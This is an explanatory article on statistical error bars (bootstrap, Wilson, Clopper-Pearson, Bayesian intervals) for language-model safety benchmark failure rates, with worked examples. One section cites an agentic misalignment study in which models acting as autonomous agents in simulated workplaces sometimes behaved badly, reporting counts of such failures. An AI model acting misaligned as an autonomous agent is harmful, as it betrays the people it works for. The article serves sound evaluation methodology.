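# Bootstrap error bars in safety benchmark comparisons of language models

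## Why a safety score needs an error bar

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts that evaluators send to a language model to measure how often it responds in a way it should not, for instance by giving technical help with something dangerous. The result is usually one percentage per model. AI companies publish these percentages in the safety documents that accompany a new model, and researchers use them to rank models from different companies. But each percentage is based on a limited number of prompts, often with a single response to each. Another set of prompts, or the same set on another day, would have given a somewhat different percentage. An error bar is a range around the score that indicates how large such differences could be. Evaluators often compute it with the bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from their existing results and recomputing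 the score each time. How much a reader can trust the range depends on what the evaluator resampled and what the evaluator wanted the score to measure.

### From prompts to a failure rate

The steps are much the same on every benchmark. The evaluator sends each prompt to the model and stores the response. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, labels each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The average of these labels is the failure rate, the share of test prompts on which the model gave an unsafe response. Some developers report the share of safe responses instead. The main metric in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is the share of responses that did not break the company's content policy, and subtracting it from 100% gives the failure rate.

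*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, July 2026) is a convenient example because it reports raw counts along with percentages. The benchmark measures how much restricted biomedical detail five deployed systems give away. Experts wrote 24 scenarios, four in each of six areas of biomedical risk, and each scenario has 20 prompts, for a total of 480 prompts. Every prompt went once to every system through the provider's API, producing 2,400 responses.

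BioDisclose uses a rule-based program to sort responses into four levels: L0 for a refusal, L1 for general concepts, L2 for detailed technical content and L3 for a complete procedure. At the benchmark's main threshold, L2+, responses graded L2 or L3 count as failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed on 103 of the 480 prompts at this threshold, or 21.5%. Its failure rate would be 0.8% if only L3 counted and 26.5% if L1 counted too. The count of 103 also depends on treating requests blocked by the provider's filter as safe, and on a grading program that mislabels some responses. The usual error-bar formulas don't account for uncertainty from the filter rule or the grading errors.

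### What the score estimates

GPT-5.6-Sol failed on 103 of 480 prompts, or 21.5%. As a record of one test run, that figure needs no error bar. It becomes uncertain when someone uses it to describe how the system behaves on requests of this kind in general. The 21.5% is then an estimate, based on a sample, of a quantity nobody has observed, which statisticians call the estimand.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) made this step explicit for language models. It assumes that a test's questions are a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions, and that the evaluator wants to know the average score over that population. Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this population the "question universe".

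A model's score depends on which questions are drawn for the test, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines one model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that gets 52. The number right would vary between sets of 100 questions with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a two-question lead could easily be due to which questions were drawn.

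An evaluator may also care only about the questions on the list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Each needs its own interval, and the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to allow for the selection of questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang gives a driving exam with published questions as an example of a test where the fixed list is enough. A safety counterpart would be a list of particular requests that a company has promised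 its model will always refuse. Most safety benchmarks are meant to measure how a model handles a wider range of requests. BioDisclose has 480 prompts, for example, but the concern behind it is that someone with a similar aim will use different ones.

The population is the weakest part of this account. Experts wrote BioDisclose's scenarios rather than drawing them at random from a larger set. The most natural population is the set of scenarios that the same experts might have written under the same rules, and Zhu and colleagues state that their intervals do not reflect variation across all possible biomedical misuse requests. OpenAI's prompts are even further from ordinary use. The company built that test around cases its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. An error bar on such a score, however narrow, applies only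 to hard cases like those in the test.

### Standard error, interval and coverage

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, caused by sampling. For a failure rate it takes two lines to derive. A single label, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent labels has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

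SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows the true p, so the evaluator uses the observed failure rate instead. For GPT-5.6-Sol, this gives a standard error of √(0.2146 × 0.7854/480) = 0.0187, or 1.9 percentage points. Because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many prompts.

With a large n, the Central Limit Theorem applies: over repeated samples, the estimates follow roughly a bell-shaped normal curve centred on the true value. About 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre, hence the usual normal interval, p ± 1.96 SE. For GPT-5.6-Sol it runs from 17.8% to 25.1%. The same arithmetic on the other counts gives:

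| System | Failures (of 480) | Failure rate | SE (points) | Simple 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44 | 9.2% | 1.3 | 6.6% to 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 103 | 21.5% | 1.9 | 17.8% to 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 176 | 36.7% | 2.2 | 32.4% to 41.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 236 | 49.2% | 2.3 | 44.7% to 53.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 307 | 64.0% | 2.2 | 59.7% to 68.3% |

These intervals are too narrow because the formula holds only for independent prompts, and prompts from one scenario tend to pass or fail together. Zhu and colleagues therefore report wider intervals, clustered by scenario.

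A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that GPT-5.6-Sol's true rate lies between 17.8% and 25.1%, although most people read it that way. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, calls the distinction pedantic and largely irrelevant to practical decisions. That is fair for someone reading one chart, but the distinction matters more for choosing between methods, because anyone can check by simulation how often a procedure succeeds. The simulation fixes a true failure rate, generates thousands of benchmark runs, and computes an interval from each. The share of intervals that contain the true rate is the procedure's coverage. If a nominal 95% procedure has coverage of only 80%, one interval in five misses the true value,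 and a reader can't detect this problem from any single interval.

### Variance from prompts and variance from responses

If Zhu and colleagues repeated their study from scratch, the prompts would change, and so would the responses to any given prompt, since language models normally choose their words partly at random. Miller separates the two. Let x be the probability that the model fails on a particular prompt. The observed label is s = x + ε, where ε is the luck of one response, with variance σ². By the law of total variance,

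Var(failure rate) = (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n

Here Var(x) measures how much prompts differ in how likely they are to produce a failure, and E[σ²] is the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Adding prompts shrinks both terms' contributions to the total variance. Sending each prompt K times and averaging the labels divides only E[σ²] by K. Miller works through a case where the failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two responses per prompt then cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

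With one 0-or-1 label per prompt, the two terms, Var(x) and E[σ²], always add up to p(1 − p), because E[σ²] is the average of x(1 − x), which equals p − p² − Var(x). So the simple formula already includes the randomness of responses, provided that the randomness on one prompt is independent of the randomness on another. Zhu and colleagues write that their intervals reflect variation across scenarios and not across repeated generations. This slightly understates what the intervals cover, since the randomness of each response affects its label and therefore the interval. A single run cannot show how much of the interval's width comes from this randomness.

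Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero removes response randomness but can leave the error bar just as wide. Zhu and colleagues set it to zero. Miller advises against doing so to reduce variance, unless one wants to study the model at that temperature. In the evenly spread case with one-word answers, temperature zero turns a 70% chance of failure on a prompt into a certain failure, and a 30% chance into a certain pass. E[σ²] falls to zero, but Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the error bar is as wide as before and repeated responses can no longer narrow it. Wang found a similar trade-off in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, response randomness was the larger source of variance at temperature 0.8 and the choice of questions was the larger source at 0.2, while the total was similar.

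Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average, which is probably the bigger worry for safety. In the idealized case of one-word responses, a model that fails 30% of the time on every prompt would have a measured failure rate of 0% at temperature zero. The effect will be less clear-cut for long responses, but the risk is still that the score understates the failure rate.

Responses do not repeat exactly even at temperature zero. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each temperature, and had a language model label each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts changed label from seed to seed, depending on the model. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did, some of them because the grader was inconsistent.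 *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped between repeated runs without random sampling, and that the flips very nearly cancelled out in the averages. Larsen's figures are higher partly because a prompt counts as changed if any of its five runs differs from the others on the three-label scale.

Flip rates give a rough estimate of the split. Two independent runs disagree on a prompt with probability 2x(1 − x), so E[σ²] is half the share of verdicts that flip between them. A flip rate of 4.3% would make E[σ²] about 0.02, or roughly 13% of the total variance p(1 − p), which is 0.17 for GPT-5.6-Sol. At temperature zero, most of BioDisclose's uncertainty probably comes from the choice of scenarios, though this can't be checked on its own data because it has only one response per prompt and system. Wang found that at the usual temperatures of 0.7 to 1,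 response randomness tends to be the larger part of the uncertainty when comparing two models. Wang studied only tests of correctness, and safety tests may differ.

### Bars of one standard error

Many published charts show error bars of plus and minus one standard error. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, uses them in its main plot and calls them confidence intervals. Their confidence level is about 68%, because that is how much of a normal curve lies within one standard error of the centre. For GPT-5.6-Sol, such a bar would run from 19.6% to 23.3%, about half the width of the 95% interval. Under ideal conditions, it misses the true value about one time in three, compared with one in twenty for the 95% interval.

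Arawjo argues that viewers treat error bars as near-certain bounds, whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals, so the shorter standard-error bars make differences between models look more certain than they are. In recent charts from AI developers, Arawjo found that error bars, when present, nearly always showed standard errors or had no clear label. The exception was METR, an evaluation group that plots 95% intervals. One Anthropic label, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", doesn't specify whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what level.

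Safety results have the same problem. Anthropic reported a 98.76% (± 0.29%) rate of harmless responses to rule-breaking requests for Claude Opus 4.1, but the caption doesn't define the ±. The 95% interval runs from about 98.2% to 99.3% if 0.29 is a standard error, or from about 98.5% to 99.1% if it is already the half-width of a 95% interval. By contrast, Anthropic labelled the bars in a chart of misbehaviour rates for 16 models, made with its testing tool Bloom, as the standard deviation across three repetitions of each test. Three numbers give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and if the repetitions reused the same scenarios, the bars omit the variation due to the choice of prompts.

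For a simple benchmark with one label per prompt, a reader who knows the failure rate and the number of prompts can often work out whether an unlabelled error bar shows one standard error or a 95% interval. With 480 independent prompts and a failure rate of 21.5%, one standard error is about 1.9 points, and the half-width of a 95% interval is about 3.7 points.

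## How the bootstrap turns test results into an interval

The normal interval needs a formula for the standard error, which is hard to derive for many scores other than a plain failure rate. The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation on labels the evaluator already has, so it needs no further calls to the model. Running 10,000 repetitions on 480 labels takes a few seconds at most.

### The procedure

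Suppose a benchmark has produced n labelled responses, one per prompt.

1. Draw n labels at random from the n observed ones, putting each label back after drawing it.
2. Compute the score on this new sample, exactly as on the original.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 B times and keep all B scores.
4. Sort the scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the two ends of the 95% interval.

The standard deviation of the B scores is the bootstrap standard error. Each label is put back after it is drawn, because otherwise every resample would be the original in a different order and the score would never change. With replacement, some prompts appear two or three times in a resample and, unless the test is very small, about 37% don't appear at all.

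Ideally, an evaluator would draw thousands of new test sets from the population of prompts and measure how much the score varied. Efron (1979) introduced the bootstrap as a substitute in *Bootstrap Methods*. It treats the observed sample as the population, gives each of the n observed results probability 1/n, and draws new test sets from it. If the sample had exactly the same make-up as the population, the simulated spread of scores would be exactly right. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes this as an extension of common statistical practice. The standard error formula uses the observed failure rate in place of the true one, and the bootstrap uses the whole observed distribution in place of the true one.

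The resampled scores centre on the observed score. For GPT-5.6-Sol they would average 21.5% whatever its true failure rate, so the bootstrap can't improve the estimate. It uses the distance from a resampled score to the observed score to approximate the distance from the observed score to the true value. If the test set happens to contain unusually few failures, the resamples will too, and resampling can't reveal this.

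Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the data the way they were originally drawn. The steps above assume that the evaluator drew prompts one by one. For a benchmark like BioDisclose, which has 20 prompts per scenario, the rule suggests resampling whole scenarios.

### Three failures in ten prompts

Take a model that failed on 3 of 10 prompts. Each draw in a resample is a failure with probability 0.3, so the number of failures in a resample follows a binomial distribution with n = 10 and p = 0.3. Efron used 0-or-1 data as the simplest example of the method for this reason. The distribution can be written down directly, with no simulation:

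| Failures in the resample | Probability | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 95.3% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| 7 or more | 1.1% | 100% |

The 2.5th percentile is 0 failures because 2.8% of resamples have none. The 97.5th percentile is 6 failures because 95.3% of resamples have 5 or fewer and 98.9% have 6 or fewer. The interval therefore runs from 0% to 60%.

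The interval's lower end of 0% can't be right, because a model with a true failure rate of zero would not have failed three times. The interval reaches 0% only because a few resamples happen to miss all three failures. Such problems get worse as failures get rarer.

### How many resamples

The number of resamples, B, is easy to confuse with the number of prompts, n. Raising B brings the simulated distribution closer to the one that infinitely many resamples would give. In the example above, that limiting distribution is the binomial table, so a million resamples would still produce an interval from 0% to 60%. Only more prompts can reliably narrow the interval.

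An evaluator can use resampling to estimate how much adding prompts would narrow the interval. Drawing 960 labels at a time, with replacement, from GPT-5.6-Sol's 480 would show roughly how wide the interval would be on a benchmark twice the size. That interval would be too narrow to be valid for the current benchmark.

Recommendations for B have risen as computers have got faster. Hesterberg notes that Efron and Tibshirani, in their 1993 textbook, considered 200 enough for a standard error and 1,000 enough for a confidence interval. In *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, DiCiccio and Efron (1996) recommended about 2,000 for intervals. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, so that two people analysing the same data don't get noticeably different answers because of their random numbers.

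Hesterberg's stricter figure of 15,000 comes from a short calculation. The value that truly sits at the 2.5th percentile will have slightly more or less than 2.5% of the simulated scores below it. To keep that share between 2.25% and 2.75% with 95% probability, B must satisfy

1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975/B) ≤ 0.0025,

which gives B ≥ 14,982. With B = 1,000 the share could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 3.5%.

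Using a small number of resamples, B, has little effect on the interval for a typical safety score. For GPT-5.6-Sol, each end of the interval would vary by about 0.16 percentage points between runs of the bootstrap with 1,000 resamples, and by about 0.05 with 10,000. The interval is more than seven points wide. A low B is a reason to distrust a result only when the conclusion depends on a few tenths of a point, as when an interval for a difference barely excludes zero.

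### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

The interval in step 4 is the percentile interval, which is the simplest kind to compute from the resampled scores.

The basic interval, which Hesterberg calls the reverse percentile interval, assumes that the observed score differs from the true value in the same way that resampled scores differ from the observed score. If some resampled scores are 8 points above the observed score, the observed score might be 8 points above the true value, so the interval should extend 8 points below the observed score. If θ is the observed score and q₂.₅ and q₉₇.₅ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled scores, the interval runs from 2θ − q₉₇.₅ to 2θ − q₂.₅, which is the percentile interval reflected around θ.

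The basic interval would be sound if the size of the errors did not depend on the true value. For failure rates it does, because the variance, p(1 − p)/n, is small near 0% and largest at 50%. With 3 failures in 10, the percentile and basic intervals are both 0% to 60%, because those endpoints are equally far from 30%. With 1 failure in 10, the percentile interval is 0% to 30%, while the basic interval is −10% to 20%. Hesterberg advises against using the basic interval in practice. In Hesterberg's simulations with exponentially distributed data, which have a long right tail, the percentile interval needed about 2,400 observations for a 95% interval to miss on each side at close to the intended 2.5% rate, and the basic interval needed more than 8,000.

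The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, BCa, uses the same resampled scores but reads them off at different percentiles. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, list three corrections that it makes to the normal interval. It allows for a distribution that isn't bell-shaped, as the percentile interval already does. It also corrects for bias, and for a standard error that changes with the true value. In place of the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles it uses

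α′ = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) ),

where z is −1.96 for the lower end and +1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into the share of the curve below it. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula returns 2.5% and 97.5%.

The bias correction, z₀, comes from the share of resampled scores that fall below the observed score. If exactly half do, z₀ is zero. If more than half do, the score tends to come out too low, z₀ is positive, and both percentiles move up.

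The acceleration, a, measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. Evaluators usually estimate it with the jackknife, which recomputes the score n times, leaving out a different prompt each time. If dᵢ is the average of those n scores minus the score without prompt i, then a = Σdᵢ³ / (6(Σdᵢ²)^1.5). This measures how lopsided the influence of individual prompts is. For a plain average, it equals the skewness of the labels divided by 6√n.

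The shift can be large. In an example from DiCiccio and Efron with a statistic based on 20 patients' blood counts, 1,179 of 2,000 simulated values fell below the estimate, so z₀ was 0.226. With a equal to 0.105, the 90% BCa interval used the 15.7th and 99.5th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th.

For 3 failures in 10, a is about 0.046, but z₀ depends on how ties with the observed count are handled. Only 38.3% of resamples have fewer than three failures, which gives a z₀ of −0.30 and an interval of 0% to 50%. But another 26.7% have exactly three. Counting half of these ties as below the observed score raises the share to 51.6% and z₀ to 0.04. BCa then uses percentiles 4.2 and 98.8, which moves both ends of the interval up ten points, to 10% and 60%, and excludes 0%, a rate that the three observed failures make impossible. MedCalc's *A technical note on the computation of BCa bootstrap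 confidence intervals* says that the program corrects the usual formula for z₀, and it would be worth checking what other software does before using BCa on a short test. With 480 prompts the problem nearly disappears, because only about 4% of GPT-5.6-Sol's resamples would tie with the observed count.

In theory, the error in BCa's coverage on each side shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the normal interval. DiCiccio and Efron caution that BCa's advantage in small samples has been less striking when the method resamples the data directly, without assuming a particular family of distributions.

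### Scores with no simple error formula

Efron and Gong (1983) described the theme of methods like the bootstrap as "the substitution of raw computing power for theoretical analysis". How much theory an evaluator can skip depends on the score. If the score is the average of one number per prompt, the ordinary standard error formula works, however complicated the calculation of each number. The formula doesn't directly apply to ratios, medians or differences between a best and a worst result, because they are not averages of this kind.

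Comparisons often report a ratio to a reference model, such as "model A fails twice as often as model B." Both rates in that ratio are uncertain. Hesterberg works through a medical example with the same structure as a comparison of two models on separate sets of prompts. Cardiovascular disease developed in 55 of 3,338 people with high blood pressure (1.65%) and 21 of 2,676 with low blood pressure (0.78%), which gives a ratio of 2.10.

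To bootstrap the ratio, one draws 3,338 outcomes with replacement from the first group and 2,676 from the second, divides the first group's rate by the second's, and repeats this 10,000 times. The resampled ratios have a standard deviation of 0.62 and a long right tail, because the ratio becomes large when a resample has few cases in the second group. The percentile interval runs from 1.31 to 3.70 and so excludes 1, the ratio when the rates are equal.

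The other methods give different answers, and theirs also depend on whether one works with the ratio or with its logarithm:

| Method | Interval from the ratio | Interval from its logarithm, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 1.3 to 3.7 | 1.3 to 3.7 |
| Normal, with bootstrap standard error | 0.9 to 3.3 | 1.3 to 3.5 |
| Basic | 0.5 to 2.9 | 1.2 to 3.4 |

With the normal or basic interval, an analyst's choice of scale can determine whether the difference is significant. This can't happen with the percentile interval, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the resampled scores. It can't happen with the BCa interval either.

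A statistician could have used a formula instead of the simulation. The logarithm of a ratio of two independent rates has a known approximate standard error, which is 0.255 here, close to the bootstrap's 0.263. But anyone using the formula must know that it exists and that it applies to the logarithm. It also fails if both models answered the same prompts, as they usually do on a benchmark. The only change the bootstrap then needs is to draw each prompt together with both models' labels.

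Weighted composites are a less clear-cut case for the bootstrap. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests language models as the software behind transit ticket kiosks and combines 22 scoring components into one composite. Calculating the composite's error bar from the separate components would require the correlations between all 22. The bootstrap accounts for these correlations automatically if it keeps each test case's scores together. But Hendriks's bootstrap comparisons average one score per case, and the ordinary standard error formula would work for that kind of average.

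The same is true of many scores for success within k attempts. If an evaluator sends each prompt five times and counts the prompt as a failure when at least one response is unsafe, each prompt still gets a single 0 or 1. A formula becomes awkward when the evaluator instead estimates the score from the overall failure rate p, as 1 − (1 − p)^k. Either way, the bootstrap resamples prompts, each with all its responses, and recomputes the score.

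Hendriks also used the bootstrap in a check of the benchmark's automated grading. Two people rated 100 responses on a scale of 0, 1 and 2. One of them, the benchmark's author, gave the same rating as the automated grader 82% of the time, with a standard error of 3.8 points. But most responses deserved full marks, so two graders would often agree by chance. Weighted kappa allows for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared disagreement to the average expected if the two sets of ratings were paired at random. Both parts of the ratio come from the same 100 responses, so kappa, unlike a plain average, has no simple formula for its standard error. Kappa was 0.53, with a bootstrap interval of 0.27 to 0.75, so the data are compatible with anything from weak to fairly strong agreement.

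Efron showed that the bootstrap gives the right variance for a median in large samples, while the jackknife does not. In small samples, the resampled medians cluster on a few observed values, though Hesterberg still finds the percentile interval "not bad". The bootstrap fails altogether for a maximum, such as the severity of the worst response on a test. No resample can contain a response worse than the worst one observed, and about 63% of resamples will contain that one, so resampling can't give a meaningful upper limit.

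Differences between a best and a worst result should also be interpreted with some care. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured how much the accuracy of small language models depends on the format of the prompt. They subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest across four versions of the same test, with 500 examples per version. On a test of classifying the sentiment of sentences, this spread was 0.084 for Phi-4-mini (95% interval 0.050 to 0.120) and 0.500 for Mistral-7B (95% interval 0.448 to 0.546).

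A spread like this can't be negative, and chance alone makes it positive. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on all four versions, four independent runs of 500 examples would still differ by about 2.8 points on average between best and worst. Reusing the same examples, as Karmakar and Chatterjee did, should make this difference smaller. Hesterberg points out that this kind of bias affects the percentile interval twice, because resampling adds it again to an estimate that already contains it. The bias is far too small to explain the sixfold gap between the two models. But a spread of two or three points would be weak evidence that the format mattered, even if the interval excluded zero.

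### Miller's objection

Miller noted that evaluators commonly bootstrap plain averages, citing OpenAI's open-source evaluation software as an example, and considered this unnecessary. The Central Limit Theorem applies to the average of any score with finite variance when there are many questions, so a formula based on the normal distribution is enough. Miller made an exception where "a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used".

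For a plain average, a bootstrap standard error has no practical advantage over the ordinary one, and Hesterberg, who is otherwise enthusiastic about the bootstrap, agrees. In the binomial example, Efron's calculation gives the variance of a resampled failure rate as p(1 − p)/n, which is the square of the ordinary standard error. A simulation can only reproduce that number with random noise added. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the exact bootstrap distribution are 86 and 121 failures, or 17.9% and 25.2%, while the normal interval is 17.8% to 25.1%. BCa would move either end by at most one prompt.

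The best argument for bootstrapping every score is that it avoids mistakes in choosing a formula. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the 0-or-1 formula for all its standard errors, including those for scores that can take fractional values, where it tends to make the error bars too wide. Bootstrapping would have avoided that error. This seems to be much of the method's appeal in practice, since evaluation software has to handle whatever metric a user defines. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) presents a framework for very large evaluations that can attach a bootstrap interval to every metric. It offers percentile intervals, with 1,000 resamples as the worked setting, and BCa intervals. For proportions, it also offers the Wilson interval, a formula that works better than the normal one when the rate is near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is probably the best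 of the three for a failure rate.

Mitra writes that closed formulas are faster than the percentile bootstrap but require distributional assumptions, while the bootstrap makes none. This is true of the distribution's shape, but Miller points out that related questions undermine the bootstrap just as they do the formula. Bootstrapping BioDisclose's prompts one at a time therefore also gives too narrow an interval. Miller's exception allows a bootstrap for complicated sampling schemes, and the benchmark's scenarios qualify, but the bootstrap accounts for them only if it draws whole scenarios instead of single prompts.

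## Rare failures and small test sets

Safety scores are often close to zero, and some tests have very few runs because each run is slow or expensive. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had language models act as autonomous agents in simulated workplaces, and ran each model 20 times per test. On one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had no failures in 20 runs. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of zero, but also with a rate of 5%, at which a model would have no failures in 20 runs 36% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap can't show this uncertainty.

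### Why the bootstrap fails near zero

With 0 failures in 20 runs, every label is 0, so every resample contains only zeros. The percentile interval is therefore 0% to 0%, however many resamples the evaluator draws. The normal interval is also 0% to 0%, because its standard error is √(0 × 1/20) = 0. BCa doesn't help, because its acceleration becomes 0 divided by 0. As *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out, an interval of 0% to 0% contains the true rate only if that rate is exactly zero. Likewise, 20 failures in 20 runs give an interval of 100% to 100%.

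With a few failures, the interval has some width but its lower end can stay stuck at zero. Suppose a test of n prompts produced k failures. Each draw misses them with probability 1 − k/n, so a resample of n draws misses all of them with probability

(1 − k/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵏ for large n.

The chance that a bootstrap resample contains no failures is about 37% when the original test set has one failure, 14% when it has two, 5.0% when it has three and 1.8% when it has four. The lower end of the percentile interval is the 2.5th percentile of the resampled failure rates, so it stays at zero until the test set has four failures. GPT-5.6-Sol has four failures in 480 prompts on BioDisclose's strictest threshold, which counts only complete procedures as failures. Its failure rate is 0.8%, and resampling single prompts gives an interval of 0.2% to 1.7%.

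The upper end of the interval usually matters more for safety, and it tends to be too low. With 1 failure in 20 runs, the percentile interval is 0% to 15%. But a model with a true failure rate of 20% would have at most one failure in 20 runs about 7% of the time, which is too often to rule that rate out. When a sample contains too few failures by chance, the estimate is too low and the error bar is too short.

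### Intervals that allow for unseen failures

Several older methods avoid the problem by finding the true failure rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. They need only the number of failures, k, and the number of test items, n.

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but changes the standard error. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate p̂. Wilson's method calculates it from each candidate rate p, and keeps every p for which

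|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96.

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With no failures, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), where z² is about 3.84. For 20 runs, the upper limit is 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%. The centre of the interval is the failure rate after adding about four imaginary runs, half of them failures, so it is closer to 50% than the observed rate.

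The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. With no failures the lower limit is zero, and the upper limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 20 runs this is 16.8%. A model with that true failure rate would have 20 clean runs one time in 40.

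The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation when only a 95% upper limit is needed. The equation is then (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is roughly 3/n. For 20 runs the rule gives 15%, while the exact one-sided limit is 13.9%, and the approximation improves quickly as n grows. Evaluators can also use the rule to plan the size of a test. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. For a two-sided interval the 3 becomes 3.7, so the rule's upper limit is lower than Clopper-Pearson's.

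A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution over the failure rates that seem possible before the test. The simplest prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. In this beta-binomial model, the updated distribution after k failures in n runs is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. If one accepts the prior, the true rate lies in the interval with 95% probability.

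For 0 failures in 20 runs, the Bayesian interval is 0.1% to 16.1%. The lower end is above zero only because the method always cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the distribution, so it isn't evidence that the model sometimes fails. The upper end depends on the prior; the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and lowers the upper end to about 12%. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian interval for a handful of runs should therefore report the prior.

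The table applies these methods to three results. The 19-of-20 result also comes from Lynch and colleagues. The values in the last column assume that GPT-5.6-Sol's prompts are independent.

| Method | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 0.0% to 1.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 85% to 100% | 0.2% to 1.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 0.3% to 2.1% |
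| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 0.2% to 2.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% | 0.3% to 2.1% |

The intervals in the last three rows nearly agree. On the 20-run results, the ends of the normal and bootstrap intervals differ from these by up to about 17 percentage points. The normal interval also includes impossible rates above 100%. It includes negative rates whenever the observed rate is above zero but below z²/(n + z²), which means 1 to 3 failures in either 20 or 480 runs.

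### What simulations found

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT, or Central Limit Theorem, is the basis of the normal interval). They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then computed intervals by each method at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. The bootstrap used 10,000 resamples, so a shortage of resamples can't explain its results.

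With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals also fell well short of their nominal coverage. Both methods produced wider intervals than they needed for the coverage they achieved. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the nominal level at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true rate more often than required, but were wider as a result. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score.

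Bowyer and colleagues found similar problems in more complicated settings, including grouped questions, comparisons between two models, and the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error. Good formulas are harder to find in these settings, and they prefer Bayesian methods. For grouped questions, for example, their method draws 10,000 candidate values of the model's overall success rate and of how much the groups differ. It weights each candidate by how well it fits the data, then computes the interval from the weighted values.

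This design favours the Bayesian intervals, because 95% Bayesian intervals contain the true rates 95% of the time on average when those rates come from the prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with true rates from other distributions and with fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal intervals. The Wilson interval's good results don't depend on a prior.

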